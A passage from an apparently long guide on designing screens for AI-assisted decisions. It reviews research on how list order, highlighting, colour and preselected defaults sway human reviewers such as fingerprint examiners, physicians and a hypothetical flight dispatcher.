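Position had no significant main effect on missed matches (p = 0.336), and examiners did almost equally well at the top and bottom. The three lower places had a combined miss rate of 28.6%, 2.4 points above the rate at the top. A rough 95% interval for that difference, which ignores that each examiner contributed many judgements, is −1.7 to +6.5 points. The experiment therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but does not rule out one of several points.

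Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when the same print appeared lower down. This may have been a sensible use of their time, because the top candidate was the true match in a quarter of all lists, while the second candidate in a 10-candidate list was the match in only about one in twelve.

Examiners who compared prints quickly were more likely to miss a match lower in the list than one at the top, but this gap seemed to shrink as they took longer (p = 0.007 for the interaction). If the fitted model uses seconds and natural logarithms, it predicts that an examiner who spends 30 seconds will miss about 39% of matches at the top and 49% of those lower down. For an examiner who spends two minutes, it predicts about 30% for both.

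This result is weaker evidence than the comparison of places, because the examiners chose how long to spend. Place affected their times, so a comparison of equally quick decisions at different places is no longer randomised. Some examiners may also have given up early on hard prints.

Examiners made 49 false identifications in the first experiment, or 0.09% of comparisons, mostly in the first two places on the list. Thirty-seven came from lists in which an examiner reported more than one match, although only one was possible. Examiners suggested that repeated or mistaken clicks were the likely cause. The other 12 errors were also concentrated near the top.

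Dror and Wertheim attribute this clustering to position, noting that some false identifications occurred while the true match was further down the same list. But they had moved only the true match and left the other candidates in the system's order, so the closest look-alikes were also near the top. An examiner can mistake a look-alike for the match whether or not the true match is on the list. Excluding possible clerical errors also leaves very few false identifications, and none in the 20-candidate lists that contained a match.

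The second experiment used new prints and changed the range of the AFIS scores. Spreading the scores further apart had no significant main effect on missed matches (p = 0.186). Random reordering multiplied the odds of a miss by nearly 1.5 (p = 0.004), but it also gave the true matches lower scores on average (1,539 instead of 2,936), so their position in the list may not have caused the increase. The 31 false identifications again clustered near the top of the list. There were too few to test whether they also clustered there in the randomly ordered lists alone, which would have separated the effect of position from that of similarity.

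In the third experiment, which varied order and scores together, position affected neither missed matches (p = 0.884) nor comparison time (p = 0.299), so the clearest result of the first experiment did not recur. The spread of the scores again had no main effect on misses (p = 0.467), although examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores. A stepwise model, which drops terms that don't improve the fit, produced several interactions, along with main effects opposite to what Dror and Wertheim had predicted, such as more misses after longer comparisons. This method can easily pick up chance patterns, so these results need confirmation.

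In the first experiment, the average effect of position on how often examiners missed a match was not significant, and the effect among quick comparisons has the weaknesses described above. Someone who reads only a summary of the 2012 journal article could easily conclude that position did change how often they missed a match. Dror and Wertheim themselves considered it premature to recommend best practices, and thought it "far from clear" that random order was warranted.

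The examiners also had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. Some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they find a match, so a false identification of the first candidate could end the search before anyone looked at the true match in eighth place. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

### Applicants, diagnoses and products

Most people who use a ranked list at work can stop reading it when they like. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, built a mock hiring dashboard that ranked ten applicants, supposedly by AI. They asked 93 people, nine in ten of them students, to choose and rank the best five applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard ranked two applicants too high and one too low, and participants had to open the applicants' details to find these errors.

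In the first task, 36 participants viewed the top-ranked applicant more than any other, and 20 did in the second. If attention had been spread evenly, about nine would have done so in each task. In 31 of the 186 tasks, participants opened no details, and none of them made an error-free selection. Participants who looked at the applicants more evenly tended to choose better, though this may be because conscientious people do both.

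Every participant saw a ranked list, so the experiment can't show how much of this the ranking caused. Seven of the ten applicants were ranked correctly, so the top ones often deserved a closer look. Someone who reads down the list and compares each new applicant with the leading one will also return to the leading one most often. Malin and colleagues recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order, but they didn't test either.

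Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) randomised the order of the options in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Physicians gave up to three diagnoses for a photograph and then saw an AI suggestion. Three buttons let them make the suggestion their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or keep their list unchanged. Some physicians saw the buttons in this order and others saw them reversed.

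When the "leading diagnosis" button was at the bottom, physicians chose it nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion to their list nine points more often. The share who ignored the suggestion didn't change significantly. The button's position therefore affected how much weight physicians gave the suggestion, even though each had already recorded an independent diagnosis.

The leading diagnosis was also less accurate with the reversed buttons, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists working with the AI and 7 points for primary-care physicians. Favouring the AI helped because it was much more accurate than either group. Its two versions were right 47% and 84% of the time, while the unaided leading diagnoses were right 27% of the time for dermatologists and 14% for primary-care physicians. With a less accurate AI, the original order could have done harm.

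Not every recent experiment finds a significant effect. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the order of two products changed human choices by 4 points, but this wasn't significant. A lower price changed them by 9.4 points, which wasn't significant either, so the sample was probably too small to detect a modest order effect. Language models making similar choices were much more sensitive, and some chose almost entirely by position. If one AI system picks from another's list, the designer should shuffle that list too.

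### What shuffling does and what it costs

Shuffling the options spreads the bias toward the first position evenly across them but does not remove it. A dispatcher who would have sent the top route without reading it will still do so, but the top route is now a random one.

Suppose this happens in 12 of every 100 storms, and that the AI ranks the best route first 90% of the time. She gets about 11 of the 12 right with the ranked list, but 4 with a shuffled list of three. To make up for the seven lost decisions, shuffling would have to improve her accuracy in the other 88 storms by about 8 percentage points. It might do so by encouraging her to read everything, but neither the hiring experiment nor the fingerprint experiments show that it would.

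The ranked list has a drawback that these totals don't show. Her one mistake in the 12 hurried storms comes when the AI is wrong, which is the case she was there to catch.

Shuffling can also slow examiners down. Suppose an AFIS list of ten contains a match, and the system ranks it first in 80% of cases and is equally likely to put it in any of the other nine places in the rest. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match makes two comparisons on average. With a shuffled list, the average is 5.5. An examiner who must check all ten makes ten comparisons either way, so shuffling adds none, although the order of the list probably does less harm in that case.

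*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) raises the possibility that people may also change how they read a list once they notice that its order is poor. It warns that full randomisation gives customers worse results, and suggests swapping pairs of results instead, which disturbs the ranking much less. An airline could do the same to measure a position effect on a long list, but for three routes a full shuffle is simple enough.

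A shuffled list needs a label such as "random order". Without one, a dispatcher who is used to rankings will mistake Coast, listed first, for the AI's top recommendation. The order should also stay fixed while a decision is open. If the buttons move when the weather data refresh, she may try to click South and select another option.

### Other ways to arrange the list

| Arrangement | Benefit | Cost |
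|---|---|---|
| Hide the rank numbers but keep the order | Makes the ranking less explicit | Readers will probably still assume that first means best |
| Alphabetical order | Carries no advice and makes options easy to find | Gives any advantage of first place to the same names each time |
| Order by a task measure, such as clearance | Helps people compare options on that measure | Favours options that do well on it |
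| One option at a time | Gives each option a turn alone on the screen | Makes comparison harder and may give early options more influence |
| Require people to open every option | Prevents them from stopping early | Takes time, and people can open an option without reading it properly |

Whoever picks the measure used to sort the options decides which one comes first, even though the order looks neutral because anyone can check the numbers. If the dispatcher's screen sorts by flying time, the order is North, Coast, South. Sorting by distance from the storm reverses that order. The screen should name the measure and let the dispatcher sort by another one.

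If the screen shows one option at a time, the designer still has to choose which comes first. A related experiment suggests that this choice can matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after seeing an AI summary and customer reviews, and their ratings followed the summary more closely if they saw it before the reviews. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Showing one option at a time also means the dispatcher has to remember nine minutes and 20 miles for one option while she reads 22 minutes and 60 miles for the next.

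Requiring people to inspect every option keeps them from stopping early, but the fingerprint examiners judged every candidate in the first experiment and still missed 27% of the true matches. A gentler measure is to make every option visible without extra effort. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) describes a hiring experiment that displayed all ten candidates without scrolling, to make participants more likely to examine them all. The dispatcher's table already shows all its options this way.

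With a long list, a designer can keep the ranking and make its uncertainty easier to see. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring prototype that orders candidates by expected rank, which is the average place a candidate would take given the system's uncertainty. A second table shows candidates the system is especially unsure about, and recruiters can choose how many to see. This gives recruiters a reason to look beyond the top few. The paper's reported performance test compares rankings as noise increases, so it doesn't measure whether recruiters make better decisions.

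### When to keep the ranking

A ranking is most useful when there are too many options for anyone to inspect. An examiner can't compare a mark with millions of prints, so AFIS has to select a few, and ranking them by similarity is a reasonable way to do that. Once the list is down to ten and the examiner must check them all, the laboratory could show them in random order. The examiner would then lose any information the rank gives about the chance of a match. That loss may be acceptable if the laboratory wants the examiner's conclusion to be an independent check on the system, but it should first test whether random order reduces accuracy.

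The dispatcher can easily read all three reroutes in full, so ranking them saves her little time and mainly serves to recommend one. If the airline wants the system to make a recommendation, the screen can openly label the recommended route, and the order doesn't need to repeat it. If the airline wants her to choose for herself, a random order, labelled as random and changed from storm to storm, is a reasonable starting point if she normally reads all three lines. If she is often too busy to read past the first, shuffling could make her decisions worse, and the airline should reduce her workload before it changes the order.

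The dispatcher also has a longer list of all the flights she is following, which the software sorts by how soon each aircraft will reach bad weather. This list should stay in that order because she works from the top, where the flights have the least time left.

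## Using size, colour and highlighting

Even in a shuffled list of routes, the dispatcher will probably look at North first if it is in a large green panel and the other two are in small grey type. This emphasis works against her when she needs to compare all three routes fairly, but similar emphasis could save an aircraft by marking a hazard she would have missed. Psychologists have studied how emphasis draws people by making one snack or laptop stand out from the others. Other researchers have shown people a pointer to a computer's choice of target, which was sometimes wrong.

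### What draws the eye

An item stands out when it differs from its surroundings. Contrast matters more than brightness itself, so a dark panel stands out on a bright screen. A pale blue route would stand out among red ones, but if all three routes were red, none would. A route can also stand out through isolation, by having empty space around it or being the only one with an icon.

Contrast may not be the strongest of these influences. *The visual environment and attention in decision making* (Lahm, Orquin and Stojic, 2021) combined 122 effect sizes from eye-movement studies of decision making and counted size separately from salience.

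| Feature of an item | Correlation with attention |
|---|---|
| More central position | 0.43 |
| Larger surface | 0.35 |
| Fewer competing items | 0.24 |
| Higher salience | 0.13 |

In the sensitivity analysis, the correlation for salience rose to 0.24, so it may not be the lowest in the table. Still, a designer who removes the green but leaves North in large letters may have removed the feature that attracts less attention. These correlations describe where people look, not what they choose.

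Software can roughly predict what will stand out on a screen before anyone tests it. BIFOLD, a German AI research institute, describes an eye-tracking experiment with product lists from a simulated online shop, in which some items differed from the rest in their image, price or discount tag. Models of visual salience consistently picked out areas of strong contrast. These models respond to visual features such as contrast, so they are poor at predicting how strongly a word such as "recommended" will draw attention.

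### From looking to choosing

The attentional drift-diffusion model is the best-known account of how looking at something longer could make a person choose it. Suppose the dispatcher is comparing only North and South. The model treats her decision as a running tally, x, that starts at zero. She picks North if the tally reaches +1 and South if it reaches −1. While she is looking at North, each moment changes the tally as follows:

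x(now) = x(before) + d(N − θS) + noise

N and S are the values she places on the two routes, and d sets how fast the tally moves. The discount θ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of the route she isn't looking at. When she looks at South, the bracket becomes θN − S. If θ is 1, where she looks makes no difference.

*The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* illustrates this with two options worth 2 each and a θ of 0.5. The bracketed term is +1 while the person looks at the left option and −1 while they look at the right one, so on average the tally moves towards the option they are looking at.

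If the routes are instead unequal, with North worth 4 and South worth 5, the bracket is 4 − 2.5 = +1.5 while she looks at North and 2 − 5 = −3 while she looks at South. If she divides her time equally, the average is −0.75 and she will usually choose South, the better route. If she spends more than two-thirds of her time on North, the average turns positive and favours North, the worse route. A green panel could keep her looking at North that long without changing her opinion of either route.

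The model fits many experiments, but two of its predictions failed in a recent reanalysis. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) used data from several studies in which hungry people chose between snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. If attention multiplies value, the last snack a person looks at should have a bigger advantage when both snacks are well liked. It didn't in any of the four datasets tested. The model also predicts that the extra time people spend looking at the chosen snack, compared with the other one, will be greater when they choose against their own ratings than when they follow them. The data showed no such difference.

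Zylberberg and his co-authors suggest that part of the link between gaze and choice arises because people look at the option they have already chosen while their hand moves to the key. This doesn't explain the whole link, and they conclude that gaze probably both influences choices and follows from them. A heat map of dispatchers staring at the green panel therefore can't establish that the panel made them choose North.

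Experiments that control where people look avoid this problem. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) pooled such experiments in which people chose between two options, so chance would give each option 50%. People chose an option 54.1% of the time when they were made to look at it longer, and 53.2% of the time when they were made to look at it last. When they were made to look at it first, they chose it 50.7% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. By these figures, a panel that only catches the dispatcher's first glance will have little effect if she goes on to read everything, while one that holds her gaze might lead her to choose the option it shows about four more times in 100.

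Where people looked last also affected their choices in a recent study of gambling. Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, asked 217 people in two experiments to choose between a sure number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. They used an eye tracker to time the message "choose now" so that it usually appeared while the person was looking at a particular option. On average, people valued a sure 100 points as much as a 50% chance of 266 points when the timing favoured the gamble, and of 283 points when it favoured the sure option. The effect is small, but it occurred even though people did not look at the favoured option for longer overall. A confirmation box that repeats only the recommended route might have a similar effect, because that route would be the last thing the dispatcher sees before she commits.

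### Bright snacks

*Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011) is the study on this subject that designers are most likely to meet. Seven hungry people ranked 15 snacks, then each made 1,050 choices between pairs of them. Eight other snacks surrounded each option, as on a crowded shelf. One of the two options stayed at full brightness while everything else on the screen dropped to 65%. The display lasted between 70 and 500 milliseconds, and people chose by looking left or right. They later ate the snack they had picked in a random trial.

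When people chose between two snacks displayed for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced their choices more than taste did. Taste mattered more in longer displays, but brightness still had a significant effect at 500 milliseconds. When people ranked the dimmer snack at least seven places higher, they chose it more than 70% of the time in displays of 300 milliseconds or longer. They chose the brighter but less liked snack at least 40% of the time when the two were closer in rank.

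In a second experiment, five people also had to keep a running count, adding one when a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. Displays now lasted up to 1.5 seconds. Brightness strongly influenced choices at every duration, and taste clearly became the stronger influence only at the longest. When the same five people answered by pressing a key, taste became the stronger influence at one second.

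The paper states that at the shortest durations, brightness had over 200% more impact than a one-point rise in a snack's ranking. This figure needs care because the regression it describes recorded only which snack ranked higher, not by how many places, so nobody can convert the effect of brightness into a number of ranks. The evidence on mental load is indirect because it comes from comparing two small experiments with different display times, rather than from assigning the same people to count or not.

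### A test closer to the dispatcher's table

*The Role of Salience in Multialternative Multiattribute Choice* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2024) used a display much more like hers. Ninety-six people recruited online made hypothetical choices among three laptops or phones, which differed on two figures such as processor speed and memory. In most of the laptop trials, one of the three had a contrasting background colour. People chose a laptop more often when it was highlighted this way than when none stood out, especially when they decided quickly.

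Individual results differed widely from the average. Hasan and Trueblood fitted a model to each person's choices and response times to see whether the coloured option began with a head start. It did for 25 people, and it began at a disadvantage for four. For the other 67, there was no clear effect on the starting point. Some of the 25 even passed over a laptop that was better on both figures, which suggests that they hadn't read everything. An airline that tests a screen on five dispatchers could easily miss the one or two who are affected.

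Both studies made one option stand out partly by making the others harder to see. Milosavljevic and colleagues dimmed the rival snack, and Hasan and Trueblood printed the other laptops in text of the same hue as the background. Some of the highlighted option's advantage may therefore have come from the others being hard to see. Small grey type under a green panel has the same problem. A designer can fix that part of the problem by making Coast and South easy to read, even if the airline insists on keeping the panel.

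### How much carries over to experts

The figures for snack choices shouldn't be applied directly to the dispatcher, because she has minutes to choose a route and the effect of brightness shrank as people had more time. But the conditions that made the effect larger do occur in her work. She often has several flights to follow, and two routes can seem about equally good.

A bias between routes that seem equal can do harm if one is actually better. North may seem as good as South only because she hasn't opened the radar image yet. Morar (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, a thesis on road-traffic control, reports that the look of an interface can have more influence on whether people seek further information than the availability of that information or the effort of reaching it.

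Factual judgments may be harder to sway than preferences. *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time* reports that people preferred the face they had seen for longer 57.0% of the time. When asked which face was rounder, they picked the one shown for longer 49.9% of the time, which is chance level. *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* (Pleskac, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also found that attention affected preferences more than choices in a matching perceptual task.

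Rerouting an aircraft involves both fact and preference. Whether the storm will reach North is a question of fact, while how much fuel to burn for 40 more miles of clearance is closer to a preference. Whether two fingerprints match is entirely a question of fact. This evidence therefore suggests that a brighter candidate print would sway a fingerprint examiner less than a brighter route would sway a dispatcher, but none of these experiments tested trained professionals at their own work.

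### Pointing people at a target

A highlight can also point to something the person is searching for, such as a weapon in an X-ray image. A good pointer saves a great deal of time because the person doesn't have to inspect items one by one. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested what happens when the pointer is sometimes wrong.

The 56 participants, all psychology students, wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay images on the real room. They studied a picture of an object made of toy blocks for five seconds and then had to find the object among 48 similar ones. In some trials, a green arrow in the headset pointed to the object. In others, a small map marked its location, or an icon kept the picture in view without showing where the object was. Participants also searched without help.

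For half of the students, the aid was wrong in two of every 12 trials. In those trials, the object they wanted was missing from the room, and a look-alike stood in its place. The arrow and the map pointed to the look-alike, while the icon showed the missing object. The right answer was to report that the object wasn't there. The experimenters had warned these students that the aids might not be fully reliable.

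| Aid | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

The arrow was the fastest and most accurate aid when it was right, but it misled people far more often when it was wrong. The map did almost exactly as badly. The paper also gives 57% as the icon's accuracy on trials where the aid was wrong, but its other figures fit 43%. Without an aid, students were right about 65% of the time overall, which is an imperfect baseline for those trials because a convincing look-alike can fool people even without an arrow.

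Compared with the icon, the arrow raises accuracy by nine points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. By the arithmetic used earlier for naming a winner, the arrow produces more correct answers overall if it is right more than about 77% of the time. If each extra error caused by a wrong arrow is five times as bad as an ordinary error, the arrow has to be right about 94% of the time. Both figures assume that people would check an arrow that is right 94% of the time as carefully as one that is right 83% of the time, and they probably wouldn't.

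The icon may have outperformed the arrow on the wrong trials because students could compare its picture with the object in front of them, block by block, whereas students with the arrow had to rely on memory. The icon being a weaker pointer may have mattered less. This suggests that highlighting a route for the dispatcher is safer if the radar evidence needed to check the route stays in view beside it.

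Warden and colleagues also summarise earlier research with soldiers who used an aid that pointed to possible enemies and was right 85% of the time. When the aid was right, an arrow in a headset helped them more than a handheld display did, but when it pointed to something harmless, the arrow hurt their performance more. The headset arrow also made them less likely to notice dangerous targets that had no arrow.

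Building an aid into the display can also slow people down. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett combined an automated aid with a visual guide in a rapid judgement task. The support improved sensitivity, but people worked less efficiently with it. Results also depended heavily on which display people used first, so an airline comparing two screens should vary the order in which dispatchers try them.

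### Marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection software marks places on an X-ray or scan that might show disease. Each mark works much like the arrow and can lead a radiologist to find something they would have missed or to order tests on healthy tissue. The soldiers' results and the omission errors of Skitka's students suggest that marks in one part of an image could also make people search the rest less thoroughly.

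An average can hide this loss completely. For example, in a hypothetical set of images containing 100 tumours, the software might mark 80.

| Tumours | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the software marks | 60 | 76 |
| 20 that it leaves unmarked | 15 | 11 |
| All 100 | 75 | 87 |

The marks help twelve more patients overall, but the 20 whose tumours the software left unmarked would have been better off without it. If the software marked only half of the tumours, and the radiologist still detected 95% of the marked ones and 55% of the unmarked ones, the total would fall back to 75, the same as without the marks.

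An evaluator needs to compare how often people find the same unmarked tumours with and without the software running. Comparing marked with unmarked tumours would mislead, because the tumours that software misses are often faint ones that people miss too. The display can also make clear that the lack of a mark doesn't mean an area is clear. On the dispatcher's map, areas without a storm symbol should look different depending on whether the system checked them and found nothing or had no recent radar data.

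### Colour as a verdict

Green stands out, but many people also read it as "safe" or "go", and red as "danger" or "stop". The green panel can therefore suggest that North has passed a safety check, even though North has the smallest clearance of the three routes. Neither the snack nor the laptop experiment can show how strongly this meaning affects choices, since one changed only brightness and the other changed its colours from trial to trial. Comparing plain, blue and green panels would separate the effect of green's meaning from that of contrast. If a blue panel increases choices of North as much as a green one, contrast is enough to explain the increase.

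A single colour for a whole route also combines several measures into one judgement. North would be green for flying time and red for clearance. Before the system can give the route one colour, someone has to decide how many minutes of flying time a mile of clearance is worth, and the dispatcher can't see that decision in the result.

Colour also divides a continuous measure into categories. Suppose a route's clearance from a storm is shown in red below 20 nautical miles, amber from 20 to 39, and green from 40 upwards. North, at 20 miles, and Coast, at 35, are both amber although their clearances differ by 15 miles. If the next forecast moves the storm one mile closer to each route, North turns red and Coast stays amber, so the dispatcher sees a conspicuous change only in North even though both routes have lost the same clearance.

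A cut-off becomes less accurate as the groups it divides overlap more. Kneeland and her co-authors had people tell short bars from long ones, sometimes with a line across the display at the dividing point. Someone following the line alone would have been right 96% of the time when the two groups differed clearly, but 68% when they overlapped more. A colour boundary makes most sense where a real limit exists. For example, air traffic controllers use a display that shades the area below five nautical miles, a standard minimum separation between aircraft.

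That display comes from Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson, in *Attention Support with Soft Visual Cues in Control Room Environments*. They showed 11 control-room operators ways to make a missed item slightly more noticeable without raising an alarm. The air traffic controllers among them preferred changes in shape, size or rotation to changes in colour or opacity. Their screens already use colour heavily, and each colour has a meaning. The study collected first impressions of mock-ups, so it doesn't show which changes help controllers notice more.

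About one in 12 men and one in 200 women of northern European descent have trouble telling red from green. Warden and her co-authors excluded colour-blind people, so their results with the green arrow don't cover this group. Putting a word or shape beside each colour solves most of this problem. Printing the measured value there too makes the categories less misleading.

### Competing answers in text

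Some systems describe each option in a paragraph, and people also choose between whole answers from different AI models. In both cases, length, headings, bullet points and bold type guide attention as panels and colours do on other screens. A longer answer takes up more of the screen, and larger items tend to attract more attention. Bold phrases stand out from plain text, and a hurried reader may read only those.

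Suppose the dispatcher's system describes North in 120 words under a heading, with three phrases in bold, and South in 40 plain words. If more dispatchers choose North, the cause may be the layout or the content, because 120 words can give more reasons than 40. Length creates a bias only if the extra words add nothing useful. Benk and Miller's results with explained recommendations suggest that extra text can persuade people even when it tells them nothing useful, although their participants weren't choosing between rival answers.

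Formatting is easier to test than length. An experimenter can keep every word the same and move the heading and bold type from North to South. Any change in the share of people who choose North must then come from the formatting. To test length alone, the experimenter has to add words without adding facts. This usually makes the longer text worse to read, so a null result would be hard to interpret.

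A shared template avoids much of the problem by giving each route the same headings, the same facts in the same order and the same word limit. If the system has no forecast of the storm's drift for North, the line reads "drift: no data". A free-form paragraph would leave the drift out, and the dispatcher might not notice.

### Rules for the dispatcher's screen

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Give all routes the same type size, background and spacing | Tested with snacks and laptops, where an option that stood out gained choices; inferred for dispatchers |
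| Keep the evidence needed to check a highlight beside it | Partly tested; the icon misled fewer people than the arrow, but the two aids differed in other ways |
| Repeat all the routes in any confirmation box | Inferred from the effect of the last look |
| Distinguish "checked and clear" from "not checked" | Inferred from missed targets that had no pointer |
| Use colour categories only for real limits, with a word and the measured value | Inferred |
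| Describe routes in text with one template | Inferred |

A screen that shows every route in the same form can still use emphasis. If the airline's minimum clearance is 25 miles, the 20-mile figure for North should carry a warning. The warning will make the dispatcher less likely to choose North, for a reason she can read and check. The same rule must apply to every route, so South should carry an equally strong warning if the extra fuel it burns would take the aircraft below its reserve.

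Whether a hazard deserves emphasis depends on how much harm missing it would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 flights have a dangerous route on the list, and that a red warning raises the share she notices from 85% to 97%, so she catches six more. If false warnings also cause 30 unnecessary detours, the warning is worth having as long as missing a danger does more harm than five detours. Flying into a severe storm cell is easily that harmful. The screen should print a 2% difference in fuel in the same plain type as everything else, because missing it would do less harm than the detours.

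## Setting defaults and the effort needed to disagree

An airline could show all three routes in the same plain type and in random order, but still preselect North. Sending North would then take less work than sending South, however carefully the dispatcher had read the figures.

### Four ways to make agreement easier

| Design | What happens if she changes nothing | What she must do to disagree |
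|---|---|---|
| Preselected option | North goes out when she presses "send" | Select another route first |
| Prefilled form or draft | The AI's text goes out when she presses "send" | Find the fault and rewrite the text |
| One-click approval | No route goes out | Open a second form and type a reason |
| Action unless vetoed | The system sends North when the time runs out | Notice and stop it in time |

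One-click approval makes it easier to agree with the system than to override it, though it isn't strictly a default because nothing happens until the reviewer acts. A designer who removes a preselected button can easily bring the same imbalance back by requiring a form for overrides. Even if the law gives the reviewer the right to override the system, the form determines how much effort that takes.

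### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, distinguish three reasons people tend to keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People also read it as the designer's endorsement of that option. Finally, it becomes their reference point, so they judge the other options by what they would give up by switching.

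An AI recommendation probably strengthens the endorsement most. A preselected option on a paper form might be a printing error, but the dispatcher knows that a system compared the routes and that her employer paid for it. The default also sets a reference point. South takes 13 minutes longer than North and burns 650 kg more fuel, but it has 40 miles more clearance. Preselecting North encourages her to see South's extra fuel as a loss, rather than North's smaller clearance.

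The effort needed to disagree depends more on the form than on the AI, except when the AI has written a draft. A reviewer who rejects a draft has to redo the work that went into it.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out version of a choice, where people got the option unless they refused it, with an opt-in version, where they had to ask for it. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Here d is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

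The 27-point difference is between a default of yes and a default of no. An airline considering clearing North's button needs to know how a default compares with a form that makes people choose for themselves, but the meta-analysis left out studies that made this comparison. If the two defaults have equal and opposite effects, clearing the button would change choices by about half as much, or 14 points.

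The results also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were cases where the default made people less likely to choose the preset option. Defaults worked better for purchases and worse for environmental choices. Effects were larger in studies whose designs two trained coders rated as more strongly suggesting an endorsement or setting a reference point, but not in those rated as saving more effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues caution against concluding much from the effort result, because few of the studies made it very hard to leave the default. They contrast this with Chile, where people who didn't want to be organ donors once had only to tick a box when renewing an identity card but later needed a notarised statement. The effort of filling in a form to override an AI recommendation is closer to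 that of getting the notarised statement than ticking the box.

Journals and researchers tend to leave unsuccessful studies unpublished, and this publication bias could inflate all of these figures. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for it and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Filling the apparent gaps raised their estimate to 0.80, but they cautioned that such tests are unreliable when results vary as widely as these do.

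A dispute over nudges in general gives more reason for doubt. Nudges change how a choice is presented while leaving every option open, and defaults are one kind. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data from a review of more than 200 studies by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, using a method that averages over several models of publication bias. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich*, restated their review's average effect, d = 0.43, and described it as uncorrected for publication bias. In the table, "Structure" is the group of nudges that includes defaults.

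| Estimate by Maier and colleagues | All nudges | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Corrected | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Corrected, using only each study's most precise result | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided for nudges that change how a choice is structured. They also found that effects differed between studies in nearly every category, so some nudges may work even where the average effect is close to zero.

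The Replication Index blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average comes largely from the correction models' assumption that true effects are spread evenly around their mean. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, the models estimate that many negative ones went unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges had small effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. After correcting the positive results alone for selection, the post estimates their average at d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

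That figure averages only the positive results, and a designer can't know beforehand whether her own screen will be among the successes or the failures. The objection about symmetry also weakens the reassuring test in the defaults meta-analysis, which looked for missing results by assuming that results should be symmetrical. The 27 points are best treated as what published studies of defaults found. An airline that hasn't tested its own form could find anything from no effect to one larger than that.

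Two other findings are relevant to the dispatcher. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had more time. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article, disclosing a nudge doesn't change how susceptible people are to it, but whether they already wanted the option does. If that holds for dispatchers, adding the note "North is preselected" would barely change the default's effect, which would be largest for those already leaning north.

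### When correcting the AI takes more work

Few of these studies involved a person checking a machine. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that did. In it, 2,784 online workers in the United States saw ten tables from company reports, each with a claim about the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The workers marked each claim correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a claim incorrect, so disagreeing took more effort than agreeing.

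The experimenters wrote the claims themselves to control the errors. They used the first three tables to make the system seem good or bad and measured performance on the other seven, four of which had a wrong claim.

Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer claims, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028), but a regression that allowed for age, attitudes and other differences found no change.

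The abstract's claim that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" is stronger than these results support. The false corrections people avoided outnumbered the extra errors they missed, whereas accuracy should have fallen if they had simply stopped caring. This may be because some workers looked for the right value and found that the AI had already given it. The pattern otherwise resembles that of the green panel in the invented example, where the dispatcher accepted more routes, good and bad, while her accuracy hardly changed.

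Whether the extra work is harmful therefore depends on which mistake matters more. If an airline keeps a dispatcher to catch bad routes, a form that makes her reject fewer of them is a poor choice, even if accuracy stays the same.

In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did seeing three wrong claims at the start. Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, though fewer than half of the sample had answered the questions about attitudes. Workers caught about 82% of mistyped numbers and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules.

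The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. More than half of the measured claims were wrong, and someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Few organisations would use a system that inaccurate, and reviewers of a better one would encounter errors less often.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the claims and another correct the rejected ones. Similarly, the dispatcher could have a "not this route" button that takes one click and commits her to nothing else until she has chosen a replacement or asked a colleague to find one.

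### Drafts

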